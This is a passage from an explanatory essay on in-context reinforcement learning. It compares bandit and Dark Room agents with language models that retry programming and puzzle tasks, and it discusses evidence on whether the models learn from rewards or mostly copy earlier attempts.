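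The exploration comes from uncertainty about the correct answer. In the 75%/25% bandit, after a single payout on the left, there is a 75% chance that the left arm is the better one. A transformer that picks each arm in proportion to its chance of being better will still try the right arm 25% of the time.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the transformer as implicitly forming a belief about which task it faces, drawing one task from that belief, and taking the best action for that task. This is a form of Thompson sampling, so the transformer should also fail to pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' 11-armed bandit.

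### When the record gives the answer away

A record contains actions as well as rewards, and the actions can reveal the task parameter. An expert who already knows a bandit's payout rates pulls the best arm every time, so the first pull identifies that arm, much as the sign in a T-maze identifies the correct turn, even though the bandit never shows its payout rates. A transformer can then predict each of the expert's later pulls by copying the previous one, without using the rewards. When it acts alone, it will pick some arm and keep pulling it.

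Laskin and colleagues trained one transformer only on expert records, and it performed poorly on their ten-armed bandit. They think such methods fail because the records show no learning. The copying shortcut is a more specific explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

This shortcut doesn't work on the bandit records from Lee and colleagues. They chose at random how often each arm appeared, so the most frequent arm was no more likely than any other to be the best, and an agent could identify the best arm only from the rewards.

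### Dark Room

Dark Room, a common test for these methods, is a 9×9 grid with a goal on one square. The agent starts in the centre, has 20 steps per episode, and sees only its own coordinates. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. The goal stays in the same place across episodes, and only the reward reveals where it is.

Every square is within eight steps of the centre, so an agent that could see the goal's coordinates would reach it in every episode. An agent that can't see the coordinates can search at most 20 new squares per episode, and four well-chosen routes of 20 steps are just enough to cover the room. The next table compares the two cases, assuming every square is equally likely to contain the goal.

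| By the end of episode | Goal found if its coordinates are visible | Goal found by the best possible search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 26% |
| 2 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Adding the goal to the observation would therefore turn Dark Room into a cue task in which the cue stays in view. Neither an agent trained by reinforcement learning nor a Decision-Pretrained Transformer would need rewards to choose its moves, since the best move would depend only on the positions of the agent and the goal.

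Algorithm Distillation could behave differently. An untrained agent wanders even when the goal is in view, and only later learns to walk straight to it. To predict the agent's actions, the transformer has to infer from the history how far training has progressed. The transformer could therefore learn to improve over successive episodes even on a task that doesn't require it, because imitating a learning agent lowers its prediction error. Laskin and colleagues didn't test this, since they deliberately chose tasks that an agent can't easily infer from its observations.

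This would be an exception to the claim that only hidden-parameter tasks reliably produce agents that adapt, though not a very surprising one. Wang, Chandra and Zhang point out that a network trained to imitate learning algorithms behaves like one because it was trained to. The behaviour needs more explanation when training only rewards good actions, as it did for the bandit agents. The argument about what reward adds to a sign applies to agents trained that way.

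### New goals and poor records

Learning histories and expert answers can be hard to obtain. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, tried to do without both. They used a 10×10 Dark Room with 100 steps per episode, training on 80 goals and testing on the other 20. Their training data mixed random and optimal moves, and its average reward was less than 30% of the best possible.

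The paper first describes a policy that receives an index identifying the task, which amounts to a cue task. It then replaces the index with a record of interactions, from which the transformer must infer the task.

Simply copying poor records would produce a poor policy, so Dong and colleagues gave more weight to the better actions. The weight of an action is

w = exp(A/η),

where A is its advantage, the amount by which its expected reward exceeds what the recorded agent would normally get from that point. A second set of transformers estimates A. Dong and colleagues set η to 1, so an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average action.

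In the 20 new rooms, the resulting model started out worse than Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, but it soon overtook both and was still improving late in the 40 test episodes. The same model without the weights did poorly. A standard algorithm that trained from scratch in each room improved little in 40 episodes.

The optimal moves in the training records tend to lead towards the goal, so the transformer could have learned to infer the goal partly from the direction of movement. A second test gives better evidence that it learned from reward. Dong and colleagues gave the frozen model a record of purely random moves from a new room. Only the rewards in that record indicated where the goal was, and the model did about as well as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which had trained on optimal answers.

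Models trained on learning histories can also respond badly to their rewards. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that after one bad episode in Dark Room, a model trained with Algorithm Distillation often did worse for several more episodes. They think the model gives too much weight to noisy returns. Another possible explanation is that a low-scoring episode looks like an early part of a learning history, so the model imitates a less experienced agent.

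Their remedy is compatible with both explanations. They trained the model to estimate how well the source algorithm was performing at each stage, and to write this estimate into its own context. On five of six kinds of task in Minigrid, a collection of small grid mazes, the remedy reduced how often an episode's reward was at least 5% lower than the previous one's. In one kind, where the agent has to unlock a door, the frequency fell from 4.9% to 0.2%.

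### Prompts that state the task

A prompt such as "write a function that returns the nth Bell number" works like a cue, because it states what counts as success. If the prompt stated only that the model should write a function and would get a score from 0 to 1, the goal would work like a hidden parameter, and the model would have to work out what to write from the scores of its attempts. Most prompts are in between, because they state a goal but leave out some of what the model needs to reach it.

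*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use the scores of their earlier attempts. The experiments used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. On the programming problems, the reward is the share of tests a program passes. The six models included Qwen-3.5-9B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

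In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B tried each problem repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in context, and did better than a model that started afresh each time. The improvement was much the same when Kwon and colleagues reversed the rewards, replaced them with random values, or removed them, although reversed rewards gave slightly worse results than true ones on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

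With 40 problems per benchmark, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. True rewards raised the final score on HumanEval+ by 3.7 percentage points compared with no rewards, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.6 to 13.0.

The second experiment gave all six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than one without earlier attempts. In another 133, it improved, but true rewards did not beat both random and reversed ones, and in only 14 did the model do best with true rewards.

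The figure of 14 probably understates how often rewards help. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would score highest by chance in at least a third of the 147 improved cases, or about 49. Since the figure is only 14, ties were probably common, and Kwon and colleagues counted a tie as evidence that the reward made no difference. But when a model solves a problem under all three conditions, the result doesn't show whether it used the reward.

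### Copying earlier attempts

Kwon and colleagues also measured copying. They put ten attempts at a programming problem in the context of Qwen-3.5-9B and counted how often it repeated one. The table shows the results for the lowest- and highest-scoring attempts.

| Context | Repeats the lowest-scoring attempt | Repeats the highest-scoring attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
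| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Seeing a bad attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, and a low reward only partly reversed this. The model's outputs matched one of the ten attempted programs 16.3% of the time when it hadn't seen them and 30.5% of the time when it had. Labelling all ten as failures reduced this to about 27%, while an explicit instruction to try something different left it at about 30%.

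To compare the two influences, Kwon and colleagues measured how much an attempt's presence in the context raised its probability:

Δ = log P(attempt | all ten) − log P(attempt | the other nine),

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. For the lowest-scoring attempt, Δ was 0.416 without rewards, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding rewards changed Δ by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

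That percentage depends on the comparison. The worst attempt had a Δ of 0.360 with its true low reward and 0.474 with a false high reward. The gap of 0.114 is about 27% of the original effect. For the best attempt, adding the reward produced a larger increase in the table (1.2 percentage points) than showing the attempt did (0.7). Copying was still stronger overall, and the order of the attempts mattered more than the reward. Placing the best attempt last raised its repeat rate from 3.0% to at least 13%.

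These results are good evidence that improvement over several attempts doesn't prove that a language model is learning from reward. They are weaker evidence that it can't learn from reward, because in both the programming tasks and ScienceWorld, reward isn't the only way to identify success. The programming prompts describe the function to write, so a model that interprets the description correctly can judge an attempt without its score. In ScienceWorld, the model is given its goal and receives observations of what its actions do.

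Kwon and colleagues mention earlier reports that language models do learn by reinforcement in context, including the 2025 paper *Reward Is Enough*. Older bandit tests, such as those of Chen and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 model before its training on bandits, provide clearer evidence, because a model can identify the best arm only from the rewards. However, that model's prompt contained averaged rewards, while the programming models received raw attempts and scores, from which it is harder to work out what to change.

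### Training a language model across several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B to learn from failed attempts. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in its context. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, training gives the first attempt credit for

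G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃.

A failed first attempt that leads to success on the second therefore earns credit of 0.6 instead of 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the attempts as independent, so it gives no credit for a useful failure.

The next table compares this method with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. Both used the same number of attempts for each training update. The figures show the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

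| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In MineSweeper, where the player has to avoid hidden mines, the model trained across attempts did worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt. On the second, it solved about 40% of the boards it had failed, while the ordinary model solved only 6% of those it had failed. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, training across attempts again lowered success on the first attempt but led to larger gains later. An agent that has learned to explore should show this pattern.

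The improvement may not come from the reward itself, since a failed attempt at MineSweeper can also show the model where a mine is. Jiang and colleagues report no test with false rewards, so their results are clearer evidence that the model adapts to outcomes than that it learns from reward.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, is the most surprising case because the whole board is visible. A perfect reasoner could plan the solution before its first move, so it would learn nothing from failing. The language model can't reliably do this, so a failed attempt shows it consequences it didn't work out from the board. A cue therefore removes the need to learn from outcomes only if the agent can work out the right action from it. That was trivial for a sign reading "left", but it often isn't for a puzzle or a programming problem.

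Jiang and colleagues also varied what the model kept in its context from earlier attempts. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it kept only its reflections, but only 34.8%, fewer than the ordinary model did, when it kept only the raw attempts. Reflections also worked better than raw attempts in MineSweeper (80.5% against 69.5%) and Webshop (92.8% against 89.3%).

The reason may be that a summary can describe what to change without including a program for the model to copy. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with written summaries, the share of outputs that matched an earlier attempt fell from 30.5% to about 12%.

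The trained model also did better on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of task and tested on two others. The model succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2% of tasks that involve moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Neither study tested models near the current frontier, and Kwon and colleagues note that models with more than 100 billion parameters might behave differently.

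### How far the comparison with small agents goes

The argument about what a reward adds to a cue applies to language models as well as small recurrent networks, provided the model can infer the right answer from the prompt.

The comparison holds less well for where the ability to adapt comes from. Wang and colleagues' LSTMs could only have learned it from training on bandits, but a language model's pretraining text already contains many examples of learning from outcomes, such as people fixing programs after an error or narrowing down a guess. A language model may therefore adapt in a hidden-parameter task without any reinforcement learning on such tasks, as Chen and colleagues' model did.

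Pretraining text also contains many patterns that continue unchanged, which may be why language models copy the attempts in their context. If so, reinforcement learning on hidden-parameter tasks could work partly by weakening this tendency, which a small network with random weights doesn't start with.

An experimenter would have to test the language model before and after training to find out what the training tasks contribute. Mittal and colleagues' guessing games would suit this, because the prompt can either disclose the regularity in the targets or omit it. The experimenter could train one copy of the model on prompts that disclose the regularity and another on prompts that omit it, then test both copies and the original on undisclosed games with new targets. If the copy trained with disclosure did worse than the original, training on a cue task would have weakened an ability the model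 already had.
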